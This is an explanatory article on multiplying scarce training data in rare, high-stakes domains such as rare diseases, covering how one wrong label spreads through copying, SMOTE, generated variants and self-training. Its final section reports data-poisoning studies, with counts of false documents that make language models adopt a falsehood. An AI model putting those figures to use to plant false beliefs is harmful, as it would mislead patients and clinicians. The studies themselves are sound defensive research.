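# Self-Generated Training Data in Rare, High-Stakes Domains: How Errors Multiply and What Stops Them

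## What does it mean to multiply data in a rare domain, and why is it done?

In machine learning, a rare domain is a class, topic or population with few examples in the training data. Researchers also call it the tail, and they call the well-covered part of the data the head. Rare diseases are the standard example, and card fraud and oil spills are others. Models learn poorly from so few examples, so developers multiply the data by copying existing records, generating synthetic variants, or having a model label or write the missing data. The simpler methods are decades old. Multiplying the data also multiplies any wrong records in it.

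If a hospital has 20 confirmed patients with a rare disease and 2,000 patients without it, a program that always answers "no disease" is right about 99% of the time but finds none of the 20. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, made the same point with mammograms, where 98% of the pixels may be normal. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, recall that a decision tree got about 97% right on the mammography data used in the 2002 paper, less than the 97.68% it would have scored by always answering "normal".

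Ordinary training pushes a model toward that useless answer because it minimizes the total error over all records and counts every record equally. Suppose the hospital's model could find 15 of the 20 patients but also raised 30 false alarms. Its errors would rise from 20 to 35, and its accuracy would fall from 99.0% to 98.3%. Most clinicians would readily prefer this model, but it scores worse on the measure that training optimizes.

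Rebalancing is any method that raises the share of rare examples in training by copying, weighting or generating them. It takes less work to discard most of the common examples, or to leave the data alone and lower the score at which the model raises an alarm. *Performance and clinical utility of a new supervised machine-learning pipeline* reports a hospital case much like the imaginary one, a classifier for a rare inherited kidney disease with very few known patients. The classifier did poorly until the researchers cut the comparison group to 0.41% of its original size.

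### From copying to self-written answers

The hospital's developers can copy the real records without inventing new ones. They put each of the 20 records into the training set 100 times, which gives them 2,000 examples of each kind. Or they keep one copy and give it a weight of 100, so that a mistake on it counts as much as 100 mistakes on an ordinary record. The two methods are equivalent for an algorithm that simply adds up errors. With images, developers usually alter each copy slightly by rotating, flipping or brightening it. According to Chawla and colleagues, a model trained on plain copies learns them too exactly. A decision tree, for example, draws a tight box around each copied patient and misses a new patient who falls just outside it.

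Their remedy, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), creates new patients by interpolation. It takes one patient from the rare class, picks one of that patient's five nearest neighbours in the same class, and places a new patient at a random point on the straight line between the two. If one is 30 with a hormone level of 4 and the other is 50 with a level of 8, the new patient might be 40 with a level of 6. This assumes that whatever lies between two sick people is also sick. That is often reasonable, but Intharah and colleagues cite work by one research group in which the synthetic points were frequently closer to real examples of the majority class than to real examples of the rare one. For this reason, some developers still copy existing patients. *Explainable Ensemble Boosting Framework for Chronic Disease Risk Prediction*, for example, uses copying to avoid creating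 artificial in-between patients.

A generative model goes further by learning the overall pattern of the rare records and drawing new ones from it. One common design, the generative adversarial network, uses one neural network to produce fake records and a second to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Twenty patients are very few to learn a pattern from, so developers often take the pattern from another source. The system in *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* starts with no patients. Its developers took the list of symptoms that reference databases give for each disease, treated it as one "standard case", and multiplied it by blending cases and by swapping some symptoms for vaguer or unrelated ones.

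Suppose the hospital also holds 50,000 old records that nobody has checked for this disease. A model trained on the known cases marks the likely ones, and the developers then train on those marks, called pseudo-labels, as if they were diagnoses. The patients are real, but the most important part of the data, the diagnosis, comes from a model rather than a doctor. Weak supervision, a closely related method, gets its labels from rules and rough tools. It is attractive because it can produce many training labels with little hand annotation. *Ontology-driven and weakly supervised rare disease identification from clinical notes* used 127,150 machine-labelled pairs for training and 1,073 hand-annotated pairs for testing.

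In the most extreme form of data multiplication, language models write entire patient cases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained their model, RaDaR, on 49,170 real case reports and 104,666 synthetic ones, which other language models had written from databases of diseases and symptoms. A larger model supplied the step-by-step reasoning for each case. RaDaR then answered 4,750 cases, and the developers trained it further on about 14,000 pairs of its answers, each containing a better and a worse answer. That last step is self-training, which means training a model on labels or answers that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. Self-training becomes recursive training when developers repeat the cycle, so that each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before.

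This practice is no longer unusual. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) lists model-written reasoning among the usual training data for recent reasoning models, though often with a stronger teacher model or an outside check on the answers. Some methods also drop the outside check. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), for example, mentions language models that judge their own outputs during training.

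### Is it worth doing?

The case for the simple methods is weaker than their popularity suggests. Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works that cite SMOTE, then ran a comparison that most papers on the method omit. With strong learning algorithms on tabular data, SMOTE ranked cases no better than no rebalancing, and moving the alarm threshold balanced hits against false alarms better than SMOTE did. Rebalancing also tends to distort the predicted probabilities. A model trained on as many sick patients as healthy ones will overestimate how likely the disease is.

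Part of the enthusiasm may also come from a procedural mistake. If developers multiply the data before setting some aside for testing, the training set will contain near-copies of test patients' data, and the test score will be too high. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications make this mistake.

However, *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) found that, on seven small datasets, examples from generative models improved prediction clearly more than resampled copies did, and that the copies sometimes made prediction worse than leaving the data unchanged. The best argument for generating cases seems to be that they can cover diseases with no real case reports, which adjusting a threshold cannot do. In RaDaR's training data, the real reports covered 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding synthetic cases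 raised this to 32.84%.

### Two ways for an example to be wrong

We call the hospital's 20 original records seed examples. A seed example's amplification factor is the number of training examples made from it. Copying each record until it appears 100 times gives a factor of 100.

Suppose a doctor misdiagnosed one of the 20 patients, who really has a more common disorder with similar blood results. This is a seed error, a mistake in a seed example that passes to every variant generated from it. At a factor of 100, the one misdiagnosis becomes a hundred wrong training examples. A generator error arises later, when the language model writing variants of a correct record introduces a mistake, such as adding a symptom the disease never causes or moving its onset from infancy to middle age. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that the risk depends both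 on the collected data and on contestable assumptions about the population they came from. The synthetic data can therefore be more or less faithful than the original data.

Synthetic notes can mislead a model even when every note is clinically sound. *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* used far more synthetic notes than real ones, and it warns that a model might learn the generator's style instead of the patients' condition.

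Either kind of error can produce label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data. With enough data, much of the random noise cancels out, but systematic noise doesn't because its errors all lean in the same direction. Multiplying the data turns random noise into systematic noise, since copying one chance misdiagnosis a hundred times produces a hundred examples with the same mistake.

Developers have some defences. A verifier is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects a generated example before training. A provenance record states where an example came from, what produced it and who or what checked it. An expert gate is a point in the pipeline that data can pass only if a qualified person in the domain approves it.

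### What makes a domain high-stakes

Errors in a model's handling of rare diseases are harmful, and few people can catch them. Chen and colleagues put the average wait for a confirmed rare-disease diagnosis at 6.2 years, and a model that misses the disease lengthens that wait. In the same group's randomized trial, 76 physicians from neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics each worked through five cases from their own field. Unaided, the trial's two groups diagnosed 11.5% and 13.3% of cases correctly. A doctor who recognises about one case in eight probably won't notice a wrong symptom in a synthetic case of the same disease.

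The remaining difficulty is testing. If the hospital sets aside 5 of its 20 patients for a test, each one moves the detection rate by 20 percentage points. A model that finds 4 of the 5 scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%, so the test reveals very little about the true rate. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) call this a circular dependency, because the shortage that makes developers want synthetic data also leaves them without enough real data to find out whether it helped. They see a workable middle ground when there are a few hundred real cases, too few to train on but enough to test with. A disease with 20 known patients does not have enough cases for this.

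### What researchers on rare diseases actually use

*Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research* (Finetti, Roncaglia et al., 2025) reviewed 118 studies found by searching three databases, one of them with search terms paired with 9,784 names of rare diseases. The two oldest studies date from 2018, and 27 date from the first eight months of 2025. Nearly 59% were about diagnosis. Images were used in 70.3% of the studies, clinical records in 19.5% and molecular ("omics") data in 5.1%. Leukaemias and other blood cancers made up the largest group of diseases, so the field works mostly on diseases where there are microscope slides to photograph.

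The most common method was turning, flipping and recolouring images, which made up 49.3% of uses, followed by deep generative models (26.1%), copying and interpolation (10.1%), and generation from explicit rules or probability models (9.4%). These shares fit 138 uses of a method rather than 118 studies, presumably because some studies combined several. Pseudo-labels and language models have no category of their own. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers language models separately, reviewing 59 studies from across biomedicine. In 44 of them the researchers simply prompted a model to write the data, and most of the resulting datasets held fewer than 10,000 examples.

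Fewer than a third of the rare-disease papers stated the size of the dataset both before and after it was multiplied, so for most of them nobody can work out how far one bad record would have spread. Where the studies gave figures, image collections grew about threefold on average, far less than the hospital's factor of 100. Few studies checked the generated examples themselves; most looked only at whether the model's score went up. Finetti and colleagues also excluded papers that reported failed attempts, so their review is a good guide to what people do but can't show how often it works.

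### More examples are not more independent evidence

Suppose 14 of the hospital's 20 patients had a fever at the first visit. The best estimate of how often patients with the disease have a fever at that visit is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 50% or 90%. If the hospital copies each patient's record until it has 2,000 records, 1,400 of them will be for patients with a fever. The usual formula will then give a standard error of 1 point and a range of roughly 68% to 72%. That range is too narrow because the copies add no information about the disease.

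Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove that cleverer generation does not escape this. They use Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data pin down an unknown quantity $\theta$, such as the true share of patients with a fever. Let $X$ be the real sample and $S$ any number of synthetic records drawn from a distribution that depends only on $X$. Then

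$$I_{X,S}(\theta) = I_X(\theta).$$

The proof starts from the probability of getting both $X$ and $S$, which is the probability of $X$ given $\theta$ times the probability of $S$ given $X$. The second factor does not contain $\theta$, so it drops out of the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$.

The theorem covers statistical inference, and its authors accept that synthetic data can improve predictive models. It also applies only when the synthetic records depend on the real sample alone, which rules out records from a language model trained on the medical literature. Kulynych and colleagues base their advice on this difference. A generator that uses only the developer's own data may smooth a model's behaviour but cannot add information about the patients the model will later be used on, whereas one that draws on an outside source can, if the source covers those patients.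 How much information it adds depends on its sources, not on the number of cases it generates. If a language model writes a hundred patients from one database entry and that entry has the wrong age of onset, all hundred may have it wrong too.

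## How far does one wrong example spread when a rare class is multiplied?

Copying is the simplest case, because every copy is as right or wrong as its original. The misdiagnosed patient's record is one of the hospital's 20 rare records, which are trained on alongside 2,000 common ones. That wrong label is 5% of the rare class and about 0.05% of all training rows. The developers then copy the rare records until each appears 100 times. The rare class now has 2,000 rows, and 100 of them are wrong, which is still 5%. But those 100 rows are now 2.5% of the 4,000-row training set, about fifty times the wrong label's earlier share.

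In general, if $m$ of the $n_1$ rare records are wrong, there are $n_0$ common records, and the amplification factor is $k$, then the wrong rows' share of the training set is

$$\frac{km}{n_0 + kn_1}.$$

This share rises towards $m/n_1$, here 5%, but never exceeds it. The share of a wrong label in the common class instead falls from about 0.05% to 0.025%, because the training set has grown.

Copying hasn't changed the error rate within the rare class, but it can still do harm, depending on which records surround the wrong one. Suppose 30 patients in the common group have almost the same blood results as the misdiagnosed patient, and all 30 have correct labels. Before copying, one of these 31 records has the rare label, so a model that predicts from the nearest records estimates the chance of the rare disease at about 3%. After copying, 100 of 130 records have the rare label, and the estimate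 rises to about 77%. New patients with those blood results will now get the wrong diagnosis.

Adjusting the model instead of the data wouldn't necessarily avoid this. Giving each rare record a weight of 100 produces the same 77%. Lowering the alarm threshold to about 1% has the same effect, since the original estimate of 3% is already above it. The harm comes from letting one rare record count for as much as 100 common ones, however the developers do it.

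The copies also add no independent patients. A standard formula for the effective number of independent examples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the number of times record $i$ appears. With 20 records appearing 100 times each, this gives $2{,}000^2 / (20 \times 100^2) = 20$. Uneven copying makes things worse. If one patient appears 1,000 times and the other 19 appear 53 times each, the effective number drops to 3.8, and a great deal then rests on that one patient's diagnosis being right.

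If each of the 20 diagnoses has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong, so assuming one error is not pessimistic.

### Rare labels are often wrong before anyone copies them

Suppose the hospital searches its 50,000 unchecked records with a rule that finds every true case and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If the disease affects 0.1% of these patients, the rule finds all 50 true cases and wrongly flags about 500 of the other 49,950 patients. About 91% of the "rare disease" labels are therefore wrong, although the rule classifies 99% of patients correctly. The hospital would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the same as the prevalence, for even half of the labels to be correct.

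The effect is smaller when the classes are less imbalanced, but it doesn't disappear. *A comparative study on noise filtering of imbalanced data sets* (Szeghalmy and Fazekas, 2024) gives the example of 500 common and 50 rare records with 2% of labels wrong in each class. Ten common records are labeled rare and one rare record is labeled common, so 10 of the 59 records labeled rare, or 17%, are actually common.

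The wrong labels are also concentrated along the boundary between the classes, where they matter most. Szeghalmy and Fazekas built 810 artificial datasets and flipped randomly chosen labels in most of them. When the number of flipped labels equalled 4% of the rare class, about 12% of the rare labels along the boundary were wrong, compared with less than 1% of the common labels there. At 32%, the figures were about 50% and 4%.

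Multiplying the hospital's 550 flagged records by 100 would leave 91% of the labels wrong, and a model trained on them would mostly learn to recognize the kinds of records the rule flags by mistake. Twenty patients whose diagnoses specialists have confirmed may well be a better starting point, even though the 550 include every true case.

### SMOTE spreads the error over more rows

SMOTE, the interpolation method, makes each synthetic patient from two real ones:

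$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the starting patient, $x_j$ is one of that patient's $K$ nearest neighbours in the rare class (usually $K = 5$), and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Szeghalmy and Fazekas point out that every rare record is equally likely to be the starting patient, whether or not its label is right.

The misdiagnosed patient is one of 20 rare patients, so 5% of the synthetic patients start from that record. If SMOTE picks the record as a neighbour as often as it picks the average one, it is the neighbour for another 5%. A record is never its own neighbour, so the two groups don't overlap, and the wrong record is used to generate 10% of the synthetic patients. The developers need 1,980 synthetic patients to match the 2,000 common records, so about 198 will be based partly on the misdiagnosed patient.

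The 198 affected rows are only partly wrong, however. Each lies somewhere between the misdiagnosed patient and a correctly diagnosed one, and on average half of it comes from each. The misdiagnosed patient's share is therefore half of 10%, or 5%, the same as under plain copying. SMOTE spreads the same amount of error over about twice as many rows.

The 10% changes with the patient's position. If $h$ of the other rare patients have the misdiagnosed one among their $K$ nearest neighbours, the touched share is

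$$\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{h}{n_1K}.$$

The average patient has $h = 5$. An outlier that is nobody's near neighbour has $h = 0$ and touches only 5% of the synthetic patients, since it can still be a starting patient. A patient that is a near neighbour of all 19 others would touch 24%. A misdiagnosed patient whose case fooled a doctor probably looks much like a patient with the real disease, and so is more likely to sit among the true cases than far from them. An outlier produces fewer synthetic patients, but they lie on long lines that may run through the region where healthy patients are.

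Some descendants of SMOTE deliberately make more synthetic patients from hard cases. ADASYN, a popular one, allocates them in proportion to how many of a patient's nearest neighbours belong to the common class. Suppose one of the five nearest neighbours belongs to the common class for each of the 19 true cases, but all five do for the misdiagnosed patient. The misdiagnosed patient's share is then $1/(19 \times 0.2 + 1)$, or about 21%, so about 410 of the 1,980 synthetic patients start from that patient. The neighbour count doesn't distinguish a difficult true case from a wrong label, and in this example ADASYN makes about five times as many synthetic patients from the misdiagnosed patient as from any true case.

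Interpolation can also introduce generator errors even when every seed example is correct. Boudegzdame, Sedki and colleagues (2024), in *SMOTE: Are We Learning to Classify or to Detect Synthetic Data?*, tried to predict bleeding from intensive-care patients' prescriptions, with 3.47% of patients in the rare class. Their model did very well on the oversampled data but poorly on the original data. They suspected that it had learned to recognise synthetic patients, so they trained a network to tell synthetic patients from real ones. It reached an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One explanation they offer is that the synthetic prescriptions contained too many or too few drugs. An error of this kind can affect all 1,980 synthetic patients, not just one patient's descendants.

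### Generated variants dilute background noise but not an inherited mistake

A generative model produces variants that differ from each other, so errors might cancel out among them. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, prove something like this for a simplified image classifier. In their mathematical model, one patch of each image contains the feature that decides its class, and the other contains random noise. This noise is irrelevant detail, such as the background of a photograph, not wrong labels. The network learns some features quickly and others slowly, and the developers multiply only the images with slow features.

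They can do this by copying each image $k$ times or by generating images that keep the feature and have new noise. Both methods teach the feature equally well. The difference is in how strongly one training step pushes the network towards memorising the noise $\xi_i$ in a multiplied image. With copying, the strength of that push is

$$\frac{3k}{N_{\text{new}}}\; l_i\, \langle w, \xi_i\rangle^2\, \|\xi_i\|^2,$$

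where $N_{\text{new}}$ is the size of the enlarged training set, $w$ is the weights of one neuron, and $l_i$ is larger the worse the network does on that image. With generation, the formula is the same without the $k$. All $k$ copies have the same background and push in the same direction, whereas each generated image has its own background and pushes only once. The generated noise can even be somewhat stronger than the real noise, up to a factor of $k+1$ on the theorem's measure, and the network will still overfit less than it would with copies.

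The experiments fit the theory fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, copying worked best at $k = 2$, while generated images worked best at $k = 5$. Images generated without a real photograph as a guide made the classifier worse than using no synthetic images. Images too close to the originals also did badly, because they repeated the originals' noise.

The theorem assumes that the noise in each generated image is independent of the noise in the others and in the real images. A seed error breaks this assumption because every variant inherits the same error. If the hospital's generator writes 100 variants of the misdiagnosed patient, it may change the age, the weight and the wording of the notes, but all 100 will still have the wrong diagnosis. In the theorem's terms, the mistake behaves like part of the feature, and a model learns features just as well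 from generated variants as from copies.

How much the variation helps depends on how much of the error the variants share. If the errors in $k$ variants of one patient have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging over them is worth as much as averaging over

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. For 100 variants this is 100 when $\rho = 0$, about 9 when $\rho = 0.1$, and about 2 when $\rho = 0.5$. A wrong diagnosis that all the variants inherit has $\rho = 1$, so the 100 variants are worth one example.

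Varied wrong examples might do more harm than identical ones. A model can memorise one odd record copied 100 times without changing its answer for many other patients, but 100 different patients with the same wrong diagnosis look more like a pattern. Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments don't test this, because they use standard benchmarks without added label errors. Their method also multiplies the images that the network fails to learn early in training, which tend to include mislabelled ones.

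A generator could reduce a seed error by drawing on its earlier training. Nguyen and colleagues' generator starts from a real photograph and the name of its class, and it has already learned what that class looks like. Given a cat labelled "dog", it may make the picture more like a dog, which would partly repair the mistake. A generator trained only on the hospital's 20 patients has no earlier training to draw on.

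### How many synthetic cases to add

Developers usually add enough synthetic cases to make the classes equal in size. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, show that this is often a sensible default but can be the wrong amount, and that sometimes the right amount is close to zero. They measure a model by its balanced error, which gives the rare and common classes equal weight, and they ask how far training on the enlarged dataset pulls the model away from the settings with the lowest balanced error. The pull is

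$$b = \left(\pi_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\nabla\phi + \tilde{\pi}\,\nabla\psi.$$

The first term comes from the imbalance. $\pi_0$ is the share of training rows from the common class, and $\nabla\phi$ is the difference between the directions in which the two classes pull the model. The second term comes from the generator. $\tilde{\pi}$ is the share of rows that are synthetic, and $\nabla\psi$ is the extra pull caused by differences between synthetic and real patients. The model's avoidable error has one part that grows roughly with the square of the length of $b$ and a random part that shrinks as the dataset grows.

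Sometimes $\nabla\phi$ is zero, which Ma and Zhang call local symmetry. The pulls of the two classes must cancel at the best balanced settings, so they can only be equal if both are zero. The same settings then suit each class separately, and the number of examples in each hardly matters. Synthetic examples therefore have no harm from imbalance to correct and can only add the generator's mistakes. Ma and Zhang simulated this with 100 rare and 2,000 common examples, and only a perfect generator improved the model. Even a generator given the exact shape of the rare class, with only its centre to estimate, made the model worse as they added more of its output.

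When $\nabla\phi$ isn't zero (local asymmetry), synthetic cases can help. Making the classes equal in size sets $\pi_0$ to one half and removes the first term of $b$, but not the second. If the generator's error acts along the same line as the imbalance, a different number of synthetic cases can make the two terms cancel; otherwise no number can. In one of Ma and Zhang's examples, the common class is centred at 0 on some measurement, the real rare class at 1, and the synthetic cases at ½. Equal classes leave a permanent error, and the right number of synthetic cases is $4(n_0 - n_1)$. For the hospital this would be 7,920 instead of 1,980.

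Nobody knows these directions in practice, so Ma and Zhang recommend trying several amounts of synthetic examples and keeping the one with the lowest balanced error in cross-validation. On records from an intensive-care database, the best amount varied with the outcome and the generator. For one type of classifier predicting deaths, it was often around half the amount needed to make the classes equal in size.

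This is good advice for a hospital with thousands of cases, but much less useful for one with 20. Five-fold cross-validation would put four rare patients in each fold. One fold would include the misdiagnosed patient, and a model would score higher on that fold by repeating the misdiagnosis. The theory also describes what happens as datasets become large, and 20 patients is a very small dataset. If a steady 5% of seed examples are wrong, a faithful generator will keep drawing about 5% of its cases from the wrong disease, so $\nabla\psi$ won't shrink to zero however many cases it produces.

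Ma and Zhang also warn that a generator trained on the same rare patients as the final model doesn't produce independent data. They suggest splitting the patients, so that some train the generator and the rest serve only as real examples. With 20 patients, this leaves very few for each purpose. It also doesn't remove the seed error, because a misdiagnosis among the generator's patients will still pass to its variants.

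A related method tries to measure the generator's error and subtract it. The difficulty is that there are too few real rare patients to compare the synthetic ones with. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, get around this by testing the same generator on the common class, where real patients are plentiful. The hospital would set aside 20 of its 2,000 common patients, pretend that these were the only ones, and generate 1,980 synthetic patients from them. It would then compare the model's average loss (its training error) on the 1,980 real common patients it had held back with its average loss on the synthetic ones:

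$$\hat{\Delta}_0 = \text{average loss on real} - \text{average loss on synthetic}.$$

During training, the developers add $\hat{\Delta}_0$ to the average loss on the synthetic rare patients. In doing so, they assume that if the generator makes common patients look too easy, it does the same to rare ones.

Lyu and colleagues prove that their estimate can be accurate even when the generator is poor, provided it makes similar mistakes in the two classes. They also show why SMOTE might need correcting. Under their assumptions, its bias is at least of the order of $(K/n_1)^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of measurements per patient. With ten measurements and $K = 5$, this quantity is 0.87 for 20 patients and 0.55 for 2,000, so having a hundred times as many patients reduces it by only about a third. In a test on handwritten digits, with one digit as the rare class, the corrected model did better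 than the uncorrected one on nearly every measure.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the generator makes similar mistakes in both classes. A rare disease may vary in ways that the common group doesn't. The method also corrects only the generator's errors. It can't detect a misdiagnosis among the 20 rare seed patients, because it estimates error from common patients, whose labels are usually much cleaner.

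### Why the model learns the mistake instead of ignoring it

Researchers were studying wrong labels in rare classes long before generative models became common. Much of the early work was on software faults, because the parts of a program with known faults form a rare class. In *Identifying Learners Robust to Low Quality Data*, Folleco, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (2009) took data on seven NASA software projects, added errors to the measurements and labels, and varied how many of the rare examples were affected. They compared 11 learning algorithms and recommended random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. They note that Van Hulse and others had earlier added simulated errors to imbalanced data, but only to the labels. In experiments of this kind, a few wrong labels often do little harm. When there are many and the imbalance is severe, those in the rare class do much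 more damage than those in the common one.

Weighting has similar problems. Zhu, Wu and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of the Noise Impact on Cost-Sensitive Learning* that mislabelled examples become a more serious concern when mistakes on some classes do great harm, which is when developers give those classes large weights.

Some wrong labels can help, though. *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise* describes a method that improves a classifier by deliberately relabeling selected common examples as rare. This probably works because a model trained on imbalanced data places its boundary too close to the rare class, and a few well-chosen false labels move it away. A misdiagnosis would have this effect only by luck, because it isn't chosen for its position.

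*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a good model often should memorise a record that fits nothing else it has seen. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Memorising that one example helps with future cases if the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the real population, but gains almost nothing if it is far rarer. With only one example, the two cases look the same, so the best policy is to memorise both.

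Refusing to fit rare examples can raise the error rate substantially. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible items, where each item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples appear only once, and an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features.

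The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled example is one of many similar ones, the others show what its label should be, and a model does better to ignore the mistake. If it stands alone, nothing corrects it. Feldman shows that a model should then memorise the given label, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. This condition probably holds for the hospital's 20 confirmed patients, since about 19 of the diagnoses are right. It fails for the 550 patients flagged by the rule, because each label has only a 9% chance of being right. Memorising those labels would harm the model instead of bringing the benefit described in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) likewise warns that memorising errors may make a model worse when the noise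 rate is high.

This also makes a rare class hard to clean automatically. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones both strongly influence the model's answers for those same examples, so measuring that influence can't separate them. When Szeghalmy and Fazekas tested noise filters on their 810 datasets, the strictest setting of one filter deleted the entire rare class in 725 of them. The best filters removed 63% to 78% of the wrong labels in the rare class and very few of the right ones. But those filters assume that the data form bell-shaped clusters, which is the shape produced by the software that generated the test data, so they would probably do less well on real patients.

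Copying can hide the evidence as well. Feldman measures how far a model $h$ has memorised example $i$ by training with and without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

For the misdiagnosed patient's single original record, this score might be close to 1, which would mark it as worth checking. Once there are 100 copies, removing one leaves 99 with the same wrong label, so the model gives the same answer as before and every copy scores about zero. To get a useful score, the developers have to run the test before they multiply the data, or know which rows came from the same patient and remove them together.

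## How many repetitions make a language model accept an error, and does the error stay in its domain?

A language model that learns from a wrong record can repeat the mistake in an explanation, use it in a calculation or bring it into advice on another subject, whereas a classifier can only put patients in the wrong class. Suppose a rare disease begins in infancy, but a reference database wrongly lists its onset as age 40, and a language model writes 100 patient cases from that entry. The next model trains on those cases by predicting each next word, so every case makes it a little more likely to give "40" as the age of onset.

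Much depends on how many other documents disagree. Let $\rho$ be the share of documents on this point that give the wrong age, and $q$ the probability that the model assigns to the wrong age. If all the other documents give the right age, the average training loss on this point is

$$-\rho\log q-(1-\rho)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q=\rho$. A model that knew nothing else about the disease would therefore give the wrong age a probability equal to its share, and its likeliest answer would switch from right to wrong as the share passed one half. If the training data contain 50 other documents with the correct age, the 100 synthetic cases bring the share to two-thirds. For a common disease with 50,000 correct documents, the same 100 cases would bring it to only 0.2%.

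The switch does seem to come at about that point. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on texts that stated the correct capital of each of eleven countries 465 times, along with false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements per country, or 52% of the total, the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000, or 68%, they preferred it every time. In single runs with larger models, 128 false statements per country were enough for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to prefer the false capital every time, so 100 wrong patient cases might be enough to matter.

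Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false texts in the training data. They took 52 questions, each with a true answer and a plausible false one (for example, whether hockey players hit a puck or a ball), restated both answers in many styles, and trained Qwen2.5 models further on these texts. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. These figures are lower than the formula predicts, presumably because the models already knew many of the answers. At every share, about a quarter to a third of replies matched neither answer.

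A model's preference often stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped quickly. When all the texts were false, the preference shifted visibly after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. A developer who tests a model only occasionally might find no error at one test and a firmly established one at the next.

A falsehood can be a tiny part of the whole training set and still be most of what a model reads about one drug or disease. *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models whose training data included a small share of medical misinformation with models trained without it. Clinical reviewers judged the generated passages for harm without knowing which model had written them. The paper concluded that medical models are vulnerable to this kind of poisoning.

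### Repeating a claim and acting on it

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models use a false claim in other tasks, since a direct question only shows whether they repeat it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about one false fact at a time, 24 facts in all. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Without mentioning this temperature, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also warned the model that its recent training had included something false, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

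With 40,000 documents per fact, most of the false facts influenced the model's work and survived the challenges, though the most blatant ones were less robust. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The researchers call this behaviour "belief", and it varies in degree.

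Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find out how many it takes to instill a false belief. The belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens (words or pieces of words). By 10,000, models mostly gave the false answer to direct questions about the more plausible claims, while more documents continued to strengthen belief in the blatantly false ones.

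The 100 cases with the wrong age of onset fall well short of that. A generator error can reach that level more easily than a seed error because it isn't limited to one entry. If the generator wrongly assigns the same symptom to 200 related diseases and writes 100 cases for each, it produces 20,000 documents with the same mistake.

### Why varied documents work better than copies

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of a single description. A model trained on these paraphrases also gave the false answer to direct questions, so variety made little difference there. But it made a large difference when the model had to reason from the claim to something else, such as the bakery's budget.

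As with Nguyen and colleagues' images, a model can memorise the wording that copies share, whereas varied documents have only the false claim in common. Varied documents also present the claim alongside many things the model has already learned, so it learns to connect the claim with them. Developers want synthetic patients to vary for this reason, but the variety that helps a model learn about a disease also helps it learn mistakes about that disease.

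Slocum and colleagues held the amount of training constant but used far fewer distinct documents, repeating each one more often. This did not weaken the more plausible false beliefs. But for one blatant falsehood, cutting the distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%. A developer who trains for many rounds on a few thousand flawed generated cases may therefore do almost as much damage as one who generates ten times as many.

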